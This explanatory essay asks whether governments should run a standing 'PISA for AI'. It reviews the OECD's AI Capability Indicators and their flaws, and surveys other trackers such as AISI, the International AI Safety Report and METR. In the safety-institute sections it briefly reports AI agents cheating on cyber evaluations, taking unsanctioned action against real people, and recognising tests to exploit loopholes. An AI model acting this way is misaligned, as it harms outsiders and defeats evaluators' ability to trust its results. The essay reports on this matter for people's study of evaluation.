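# Should governments run a standing "PISA for AI" to track AI capabilities?

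## What is a "PISA for AI", and how far has the OECD got with it?

A "PISA for AI" is a proposal for a permanent public body to officially measure, on a fixed schedule, what AI can do compared with people. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, and its name refers to the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a recurring test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. On 3 June 2025 the OECD published a first step, a beta (trial) version of its AI Capability Indicators. These are nine five-level scales for rating AI against human abilities such as language and problem solving. They are separate from the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy* test, which will assess students, and from the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) uses to rate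 countries.

The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with existing measures of AI capabilities. AI researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, but hardly anyone outside the field can say what a given score means for a school or an employer. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD post that accompanied the indicators, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The post says no one really knows whether that makes AI ready for use throughout the economy. The European Union's AI Act also requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities, so some governments need an answer for legal reasons.

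### How PISA works

PISA began in 2000, and the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* covers its ninth round. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part, and the OECD estimates that they represented about 33 million 15-year-olds.

All of them draw on the same pool of translated questions, so scores in Portugal and Japan are roughly comparable. The organisers pick schools at random, then pupils within each school, under rules meant to make the sample resemble the country's 15-year-olds. The OECD publishes a warning about countries that break the rules. For 2025 it advised caution with the results of Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States, each of which missed at least one sampling standard.

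The test has also followed a set three-year cycle, according to the British education magazine Tes, although the pandemic delayed one round to 2022. The main subject rotates, and the next round, which the OECD has scheduled for 2029, will focus on reading.

PISA results can be compared over time because each round reuses some questions from earlier rounds, which the organisers keep secret. If average scores fall, the students may be weaker or the new questions may be harder. Statisticians can tell these explanations apart, and place every round on one scale, because students in different years have answered some of the same questions. Using this scale, the OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that average reading scores among its members fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, mathematics by 22 and science by 7, where 20 points is worth roughly a year of learning.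 A single test could not have produced these figures, which come from a standing measure, meaning one that a permanent body repeats on a schedule so that results stay comparable.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The common test is the easiest part of PISA to apply to AI. A tester with access to several AI systems can give them all the same questions, at far lower cost than testing students in thousands of schools.

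PISA's sampling does not carry over to AI. PISA tests a sample of Norway's 15-year-olds because a ministry wants to know the average and spread for the whole population. There is no comparable population of AI systems. A small number of companies build the leading models, each in several versions, and an average over all of them would be useless. Governments mostly want to know how far the best systems have got. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the chapter of the OECD's June 2025 report that sets out the method, therefore defines a rating as the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably, and adds that any particular system may lack parts of the ability. Different kinds of system may also lead on different scales, so the ratings together describe a composite rather than a single system that could be tested. In the first ratings, language models came top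 for language, while the OECD put AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google, among the leaders for creativity.

A PISA for AI could also run on a regular cycle, but its rounds would need to be more frequent than PISA's. Three or four years between rounds suits school systems, which change slowly. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4 did much better on PISA's own questions.

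Repeating questions from one round to the next is the hardest feature of PISA to keep in a test for AI. To test a model that runs on a company's computers, the tester normally has to send the questions there, and any question that reaches the open internet may end up in the next model's training data. Also, once the best systems answer nearly all the questions correctly, a point known as saturation, the questions can't measure further progress. PISA has never had this problem because the 15-year-olds of 2025 were not vastly more able than those of 2000.

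The OECD tries to get round this by measuring AI against human abilities. It describes these as "relatively fixed over time", so a scale based on them should stay usable as benchmarks come and go. The written description of each level serves the same purpose as repeated questions in PISA, but less well, because somebody has to judge whether AI fits the description, and a different panel two years later may read the same words more strictly.

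### From a pilot study to nine scales

The OECD's first attempts used tests designed for people, but relied on experts to judge how AI would do instead of having AI take the tests. In a 2016 pilot, it asked 11 experts which questions AI could answer in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving for people aged 16 to 65. Their judgements indicated that AI already outperformed most adults on basic information-processing tasks. In 2019 the OECD began a full project, AI and the Future of Skills, in its Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, with some of the funding coming from the German labour ministry.

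In the foreword to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's Director for Education and Skills, wrote that the project was "taking the first steps towards building a 'PISA for AI'". He wanted a baseline against which the OECD could track AI over the long term. For the volume, psychologists and computer scientists looked for suitable tests in their fields, from neuropsychological tests for children to the examinations that German manufacturing technicians sit at the end of their training.

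Two years later the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reported how several of these methods had worked in practice. In 2021/22 the team repeated the adult-skills exercise with 15 computer experts, for literacy and numeracy only. In 2022 it used science questions from PISA and tried to recruit a much larger group, offering various incentives to take part. Small groups of experts discussed their ratings in the adult-skills studies, while the PISA study relied on combining numerical ratings from many people. Other experts rated AI on tasks from working life, such as nursing and product design. The project also examined direct tests of AI systems, including those run by the French and American national measurement laboratories.

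Experts found it hard to agree, especially in domains that were new to them. The OECD concluded that it could not rely on expert judgement alone and decided to combine expert ratings with the results of direct tests.

After the release of ChatGPT, the OECD gave PISA questions to the models behind it and published a comparison with students in July 2023. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, GPT-3.5 solved 73% of the reading questions and 66% of the science questions, while GPT-4 solved 85% and 84%. Both models did better than students in these two subjects but worse in mathematics. These results are now out of date. The OECD has since listed mathematics, along with reading and scientific reasoning, among the areas where AI is starting to outpace humans.

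### Why the OECD does not give AI the PISA test

The OECD decided against continuing to test each new model on PISA and publish the scores because of concerns about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its designers say it measures.

A PISA question is meant to indicate a broader ability. A student who reads a bus timetable correctly in the exam can probably also read a price list or a tax form, because in people these skills tend to go together. Long experience of testing people supports that inference. It is much weaker for machines, because their strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. The OECD borrows the phrase "jagged frontier" to describe this unevenness. A pocket calculator beats every 15-year-old at long division but can't plan a household budget. Similarly, the project team notes that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests like PISA, but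 that the scores don't show whether AI could manage a classroom of rowdy children, place a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract.

Human tests also leave out whatever almost every human can do. No school exam tests whether a student can cross a room without bumping into furniture or notice that a listener has taken offence. A machine may fail at these things, and a test designed for humans would not show it. The 2021 volume has a chapter on this kind of common sense at work, covering spatial navigation, the handling of objects and social interaction.

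A language model may also answer a PISA question correctly because it is recalling the answer from its training data. Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and the OECD has released sample PISA questions to the public over the years. The OECD could reduce this problem by writing new questions and keeping them secret. But even a new question measures ability indirectly, and its designers know which ability a correct answer indicates only when a person gives it.

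For economic policy, it may not matter whether an AI system reasons as a person would, because employers have little reason to care as long as it does the work correctly. This is a reason to test AI on the work itself, and PISA includes very few tasks that people do at work. The OECD concludes that tests such as PISA are useful mainly as inspiration for new tests, which would have to be designed for AI from the start.

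For many abilities no such tests exist yet, so the indicators make do without them. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts described five levels for each ability, from level 1, which AI solved long ago, to level 5, which matches all aspects of the human ability. To place AI on each scale the OECD used published benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems, and it asked experts to fill the gaps. Another 25 researchers reviewed the work in late 2024. The ratings describe AI as it stood in November 2024 and, by the OECD's summary, put it between levels 2 and 3. (The team also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness. The OECD printed it in the technical report and left it out of the beta version.)

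The indicators are quite different from PISA. In PISA, the OECD oversees the writing of the questions, has students answer them under controlled conditions and publishes the results. The indicators rest on other people's tests and on experts' interpretation of them, so they are more like a literature review with a grade at the end.

### The timetable of 2025

The OECD meant to go further. Its 2025 report listed four follow-ups, to begin once the beta version had been "suitably refined".

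The first planned step was regular updates. Staff would watch for better results on the benchmarks already linked to the scales, search the literature for new benchmarks, and use both to describe AI's current level. The project's network of researchers would check these descriptions. Expert groups would study the field's main research plans and identify which missing abilities might be close to a breakthrough. A monthly survey of experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, would cover abilities that public benchmarks do not yet assess. Finally, the OECD would identify the levels that have no adequate test and develop a testing programme for them. Only this last step would make the project comparable to PISA, because it would produce results from the OECD's own tests.

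| Planned step | Date given in June 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular updates | First update at the beginning of 2026 | No new ratings published |
| Forecasts of breakthroughs | First attempt in 2026 | None published |
| Monthly expert survey | Recruitment in 2025, launch in 2026 | No results published |
| New tests | Workshop in 2026, development from 2027 | No public sign of the workshop; development not yet due |

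The update is the clearest miss, because the team had promised unconditionally, in a June 2025 post, to update the scales in early 2026. By February 2026 the team was instead asking for evidence and partners through the European Commission's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which still described the indicators as a beta version. The call's two priorities for the year were keeping the indicators up to date and linking them to job tasks and skills. It did not mention the survey, the forecasts or the new tests.

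Work on jobs has moved faster. A conference session on 1 April, OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026), introduced a database of occupations built on the indicators, and a working paper followed on 26 May. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the abilities an occupation requires with AI's levels on the nine scales. The smaller the gap, the more exposed the occupation. By this measure, routine information processing and administrative work are closest to AI's present abilities, and jobs that require contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding and responsibility are furthest away. The measure is a concrete product, and probably the one that labour ministries wanted most. But it can only be as current as the ratings it uses, and the only ratings the OECD has published date from November 2024.

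Later documents show no change. The project's site, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured the exposure measure in June 2026 but no new ratings. In its June 2025 report, the OECD promised a first full version of the indicators after feedback and the development of "a systematic updating protocol", but that version has not appeared. The most recent official description comes from the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, where Karamanli (2026) wrote on 8 September, in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, that the indicators were "currently published in beta form". Nothing public since then suggests otherwise, although the team may have new ratings in draft. The team has delivered an online repository, to which AI researchers can submit benchmarks for the OECD and its experts to review. The project lists nine staff,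 two of them assistants, which may explain part of the delay.

A delay of this length would do little harm to PISA, whose results go out of date slowly, but the AI ratings have gone out of date much faster. They don't cover reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The team had left those models for the next edition.

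## How do the OECD's indicators rate AI, and do the ratings hold up?

As of November 2024, the OECD rated AI at level 3 on four of its nine scales and at level 2 on the other five. Some of its reasons have since turned out to be wrong, and the ratings fall in a narrow range partly because of how the experts designed the scales.

### How the experts built a scale

Each OECD scale divides a human ability into dimensions. For language, the OECD lists six: the meaning a system can handle, the forms of communication (such as speech and text), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. Each scale has five levels, which grow more demanding on every dimension. A level 1 language system matches keywords in a single language and has no knowledge of the world. At level 3 it reliably produces correct meanings and shows some reasoning. At level 5 it picks up tone and humour,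 thinks critically and can learn any language from a small amount of data.

The teams then linked evidence to the levels. The language team sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers in the field use, and matched typical tasks to levels: keyword search to level 1, working out the grammar of a sentence to level 2, and scoring essays to level 3. The vision team examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half of them performed at level 2, only three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The team also used the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT to collect judgements on 32 component abilities. It concluded that level 3 was the highest at which any system performed robustly.

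Other teams had much less evidence and had to rely more on expert judgment. The manipulation scale draws on 11 benchmark tasks, but its author found no benchmark that covers levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark. For knowledge, learning and memory, the author inferred what systems could do from their design, without measuring their performance.

Even a good benchmark score is hard to turn into a level. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of an average score of 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark, which hardly helps predict whether a system will solve a particular problem or how well it will do on other mathematics benchmarks, because the score depends on the questions as well as the system. The team for metacognition (the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning) partly addressed this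 problem by estimating how much metacognition each question in three benchmarks demands, then comparing language models' performance with those estimates. This is the closest the project comes to PISA's method, since both place questions and test-takers on the same scale.

### The nine ratings

The table gives the OECD's ratings, the systems that earned them and some of what AI would need for the next level.

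| Scale | Level, November 2024 | Leading systems | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Interpreting context properly; continuous learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Reading body language and inferring intentions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic planners and solvers | Solving problems described in everyday language |
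| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Refining work to suit its context |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Evaluating its own knowledge; integrating unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Learning step by step from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
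| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Working in moderately cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Multi-step tasks; reliable work alongside people |

Two systems can have the same level for different reasons. GPT-4o is rated level 2 for social interaction because it has a strong memory of past conversation, although it has no body and no sense of identity. The robot dog AIBO is also rated level 2. It has a body and some basic perception of people but is worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

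### Problem solving, level by level

The problem-solving scale ranks problems largely by how much work it takes to turn a situation into a solvable problem. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the scale, argue in the OECD's description of it that the hardest remaining problems require common sense and social reasoning, which people use to notice and structure everyday problems.

A delivery firm can illustrate the levels. At level 1, someone supplies the addresses, distances and van capacities as numbers and constraints, and the system finds the cheapest routes. At level 2 it can also use the trade's usual concepts to work out how a situation will develop, for example that a van stuck in traffic will miss its unloading slot and its chilled goods will start to warm. At level 3 the manager can describe the problem in ordinary words, and the system builds the structured version itself.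 At level 4 the system notices from how drivers and customers deal with each other that something is wrong, and works out what needs solving without anyone describing the problem. Level 5 covers problems that span several fields and affect one another, as when new routes raise questions of employment law and drivers' health.

The OECD gave AI its level 2 rating because of symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules and logic. Its examples include planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and satisfiability solvers, which look for a way to meet many logical conditions at once. In narrow areas such as logistics planning, these programs are far better than people.

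Language models accept problems in everyday language, which is a level 3 capability. But the experts marked them down for being brittle, meaning that a model that solved one problem could fail on a similar one, partly because of hallucination (confidently producing false information). They judged the kinds of problem these models could handle to be closer to level 1. They took a similar view of the preview version of o1, an early reasoning model released shortly before they settled the ratings.

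This rating was debatable even in 2024. The level 1 description mentions logical constraints, planning and scheduling, which are what planners and satisfiability solvers do. If the scale ranks kinds of problem, being superhuman at a level 1 problem should not earn a system level 2. The level 3 description compares its problems to word problems on standardised human tests. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 84% of the science questions that the OECD took from PISA. That may be too low to count as reliable, but the level descriptions contain no pass mark, so the experts had to decide for themselves.

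### The mathematics of 2026

The OECD gave language models a 2 for creativity, and AI's overall rating of 3 came from AlphaZero. It argued that language models are "unable to generate outputs substantially distinct from existing human knowledge" because they work with probabilities and learn from text that people wrote. That argument applies to any language model, including future ones.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's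 language model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the OECD's claim about language models is wrong. Newer models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which may have made the difference. But they still work with probabilities and start from human text, both of which the OECD had treated as the obstacle.

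It is less clear whether the proofs show that the ratings are out of date, though this is plausible for problem solving. The experts withheld level 3 because language models were brittle, and one false step is enough to ruin a proof. A model that can help build a valid proof of this length has largely overcome the weakness in formal reasoning that the experts saw in 2024.

However, a level is supposed to reflect reliable performance across a whole ability, and a few famous results are weak evidence of that. The public hears much less about the conjectures that the same models tried and failed to settle than about their successes. With Lean, a system can also produce a thousand faulty arguments and discard each one when the checker rejects it, whereas a nurse or a bookkeeper can rarely check a decision this way before acting. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far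 outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The problem-solving scale also doesn't really capture an achievement of this kind. The Riemann hypothesis is stated precisely in standard mathematical terms, so it is a level 1 or level 2 problem by the OECD's descriptions. The levels depend on how a problem is presented and how much understanding of people and situations it takes, and hardly at all on how difficult it is to solve. A word problem from a school exam therefore belongs to level 3. An AI system could settle every open conjecture in mathematics and remain at level 2, so a minister who relied on the rating would have had no warning of what happened in 2026.

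The creativity scale has a similar difficulty. Level 5 covers world-class, transformative work, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely qualifies. But a level 5 system must also decide for itself what to produce and when, and a person chose the problem Claude was working on. That could leave Claude at level 4, where one of the examples is a funny and personal wedding speech.

The evidence suggests that problem solving should now be rated at least 3. The language rating should probably be reviewed as well, because the experts put GPT-4o at the very bottom of level 3 partly for its weak analytical reasoning. The proofs don't affect the ratings for manipulation or robotic intelligence, and they have very little effect on the rating for social interaction, where a language model is marked down for lacking a body however well it reasons.

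### Faults in the scales

New ratings would not fix the problems in the scales themselves, several of which the OECD admits. One is that it has published two different rules for awarding a level. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described at that level, but in its chapter on method, it says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. The choice of rule can change a rating by a whole level. The experts found that GPT-4o reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn as it went along, but they gave it a 3 for language because it met most of the other requirements. Under the stricter rule, it would have got a 2.

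The scales are also inconsistent about which humans AI has to match. Level 5 requires ordinary human sight for vision, a skilled worker's dexterity for manipulation and the work of world-class creators for creativity. The OECD acknowledges that some scales use average people and others experts, and says it needs to make the baselines more consistent or vary them deliberately. It also suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. No human would meet this benchmark, because level 5 includes learning any language on the fly and having an unlimited social memory.

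The OECD's scales place hallucination at different levels. Critical evaluation of one's own knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but critical thinking appears only at level 5 of the language scale, as does overcoming hallucination on the knowledge scale. A developer who solved the problem would therefore meet a level 3 requirement on one scale and a level 5 requirement on another. The OECD says that the experts disagreed about how hard hallucination will be to fix, and that future versions may need to harmonise the scales. Separate teams wrote the scales, ranging from a single author for manipulation to 14 for social interaction, so some mismatch was likely.

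The examples do not always fit their levels either. In one OECD example of level 5 metacognition, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, or something similar, and email it to a colleague, which is a routine task for an AI agent in 2026. In a level 1 example, a robot has to adapt a soup recipe for lactose-intolerant guests, obtain the ingredients and say how long the cooking will take.

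Every rating is a 2 or a 3 partly because of how the scales were built. The OECD explains that the experts put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what it had yet to achieve at the upper ones, so AI was bound to come out near the middle. *From PISA to AI* nonetheless describes AI as "still well behind humans across all scales". There may be good evidence for that on many scales, but a rating of 2 or 3 is not evidence for it. If experts rewrite the levels in later editions around whatever AI still does poorly, AI could stay at 2 or 3 indefinitely, however much it improves. To prevent this, the OECD would have to keep the old wording, or at least rate new systems on both the old and new versions.

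The five ordered levels also cannot show how fast AI is improving. The method does not ensure that the steps between levels are equal, and a system can improve a great deal without leaving its level. If the rating for problem solving rose from 2 to 3 in the next edition, readers would know that AI had passed the threshold for level 3, but not by how much, or how soon it might reach level 4.

### From ratings to jobs

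These weaknesses have practical consequences because the OECD already uses the indicators to compare AI with jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* turns the comparison into a number, the "AI Capability Gap index", to assess how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years.

In its 2025 plan for the method, the OECD applied the calculation to a teaching task from O*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations. It tentatively judged that the task, adapting lessons and materials to the needs of different students, requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's ratings on those scales were 3, 2 and 2, leaving gaps of 2, 3 and 2. Simply adding the gaps gives a total of 7.

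InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports the following results for whole groups of occupations.

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero, so by this measure AI already has roughly the abilities their jobs require. Those jobs will not necessarily disappear. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* notes that the OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, and that the actual effects will also depend on costs, regulation and what employers and societies choose to do.

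The comparison presumably still uses AI ratings from November 2024. If AI has since risen to level 4 in language and level 3 in problem solving, the gap for the teaching task would fall from 7 to 5, although the task itself has not changed. A file clerk's gap, however, is already close to zero, so the finding about clerical work would still hold after an update. Results are most likely to change for jobs that require slightly more than AI's rated abilities. According to InvestmentNews, a rise of one level in AI's cognitive abilities would also expose jobs in computing, mathematics, business and finance, along with those of some managers and life scientists. A labour ministry that used the current figures to plan retraining could miss these workers.

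The index can also make AI look more capable than it is, because it compares each job with the best AI rating on every scale, and different systems received those ratings. In November 2024, a job that required level 3 in language and level 2 in problem solving would have had no gap on either scale. But the OECD team rated language models only 1 for problem solving, and the symbolic planners that received the 2 could not hold a conversation. An employer would have had to combine the two kinds of system to meet both requirements.

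A total also doesn't show which ability is missing. Food preparation and serving has a gap of 2.5, less than half that of legal work. But the OECD lists unloading a dishwasher as a typical level 4 manipulation task, two levels above AI's rating. A robot that can't do this is of limited use in a kitchen, even if its other gaps are small. Much legal work consists of reading and drafting, which a language model can take over even if it falls short of a lawyer on several scales.

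## What do safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report, AI companies and independent evaluators already measure?

Most of the other organisations that track AI publish results far more often than the OECD, whose ratings still describe November 2024. Government safety institutes test leading models, a team of international experts reviews the research, AI companies report on their own models, and independent evaluators run public tests. But none of them rates AI across the whole range of human abilities.

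### Safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government funds, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. AISI initially shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) gave the first public overview. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's main subjects as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people.

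AISI compares models with people at different career stages. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed half. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with scientists who hold PhDs.

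AISI had not published a second edition by late November 2026, but it publishes individual results as they come. In May it reported that the doubling time in cyber had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Companies give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, in some cases before release. Its subjects reflect a security ministry's concerns, so it has little on ordinary office work, apart from a pilot productivity study, and almost nothing on physical tasks.

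Its testers have also found that a score depends heavily on how they run the test. When they let AI agents use more computing power, the agents solved harder tasks and the apparent speed of progress changed. They found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. Such tests can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

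AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The two tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. AISI also estimated that two other recent open models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. A ministry can use such estimates directly to judge how long it has to prepare for a freely available hacking tool.

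CAISI doesn't publish a regular series, and it has a national purpose. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's international work as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Governments elsewhere may be slow to treat its test results as neutral, even if they are accurate.

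### The institutes' network

Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of such institutes. The network was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator.

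The members then tried to agree on what good measurement is. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. The members also agreed that evaluators should make the main findings clear to non-specialists and check performance in different languages.

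Members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, which tests to run first when money is short, or how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities. They also disagreed about how flexible a standard report template should be, and did not know how best to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France have since published papers on three of these five questions, but each paper gives one member's view.

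In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance, *Best Practice*. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It advises evaluators to avoid saturated benchmarks, keep questions private where possible and make sure that any human baseline is statistically robust. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

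The guidance leaves out tests of AI agents, assessments that need specialist judges, and studies of how much AI helps people with a task. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, and a PISA for AI would have to do both. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next. The network has held joint testing exercises, but it has no common set of questions for every new model and no common score.

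### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The report synthesises existing research and includes no tests of its own, so it requires no access to models, and its human baselines come from the original studies.

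In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Leading systems that answer expert-level science questions can still fail to count the objects in a picture. Models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

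Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who lead the project, give further reasons for the gap in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for the news site Transformer. Real problems are more varied than test questions, and developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to practical use. The article cites results from 2025. The leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% in less than a year, while success on realistic workplace tests, such as simulated customer service, remained below 40%.

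The International AI Safety Report published its first "Key Update", a shorter report between annual editions, in October 2025. The first annual edition had appeared that January, when reasoning models were new and their importance was uncertain. Nine months later, all the major general-purpose models used reasoning. If a literature review can't keep up on an annual schedule, a body that also has to write and run its own tests will find it harder.

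The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Like the Safety Report, the panel synthesises evidence and has no mandate to run a testing programme. The 2026 Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced AI, partly to avoid duplicating work on broader concerns such as human rights and fairness.

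### AI companies

AI companies can test a model months before anyone else. When they release it, they usually publish a system card describing the tests and results. Since the leading companies release several models a year, system cards are among the most frequent sources of new evidence. Companies can also test a model without its safeguards and search its training data for the test questions, which outsiders can rarely do.

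The companies pay for this work and have a stake in the results. High scores attract customers, while evidence of danger may delay a release or bring in regulators. But company research can be informative, and is sometimes unflattering to the company. In 2025 OpenAI asked experts to compare AI's work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations, on tasks with precise instructions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the experts rated the leading system's work as equal to or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. That system was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

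Companies also study how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the occupational tasks they resemble, using O*NET, the database the OECD drew on for its teaching example. Such studies are good evidence of what people ask AI to do but weaker evidence of how well AI does it, and they miss abilities that customers have not yet tried to use.

Some companies let outsiders check their claims, though on restrictive terms. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to the model and some internal information. METR (2026) judged the model substantially more capable than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR did the work unpaid and wrote the first draft of its summary for the system card. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

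METR saw much more internal evidence for a separate study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence behind METR's independent opinion.

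### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It does not measure how long the AI works, which is typically several times less than a person would need for the tasks the AI completes.

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, used 170 tasks. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project beforehand. A "two-hour task" is therefore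 one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less.

Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply its success rate falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, its chance of success is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR repeats the process for new models and compares their horizons with their release dates to find the doubling time.

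Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest figures in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

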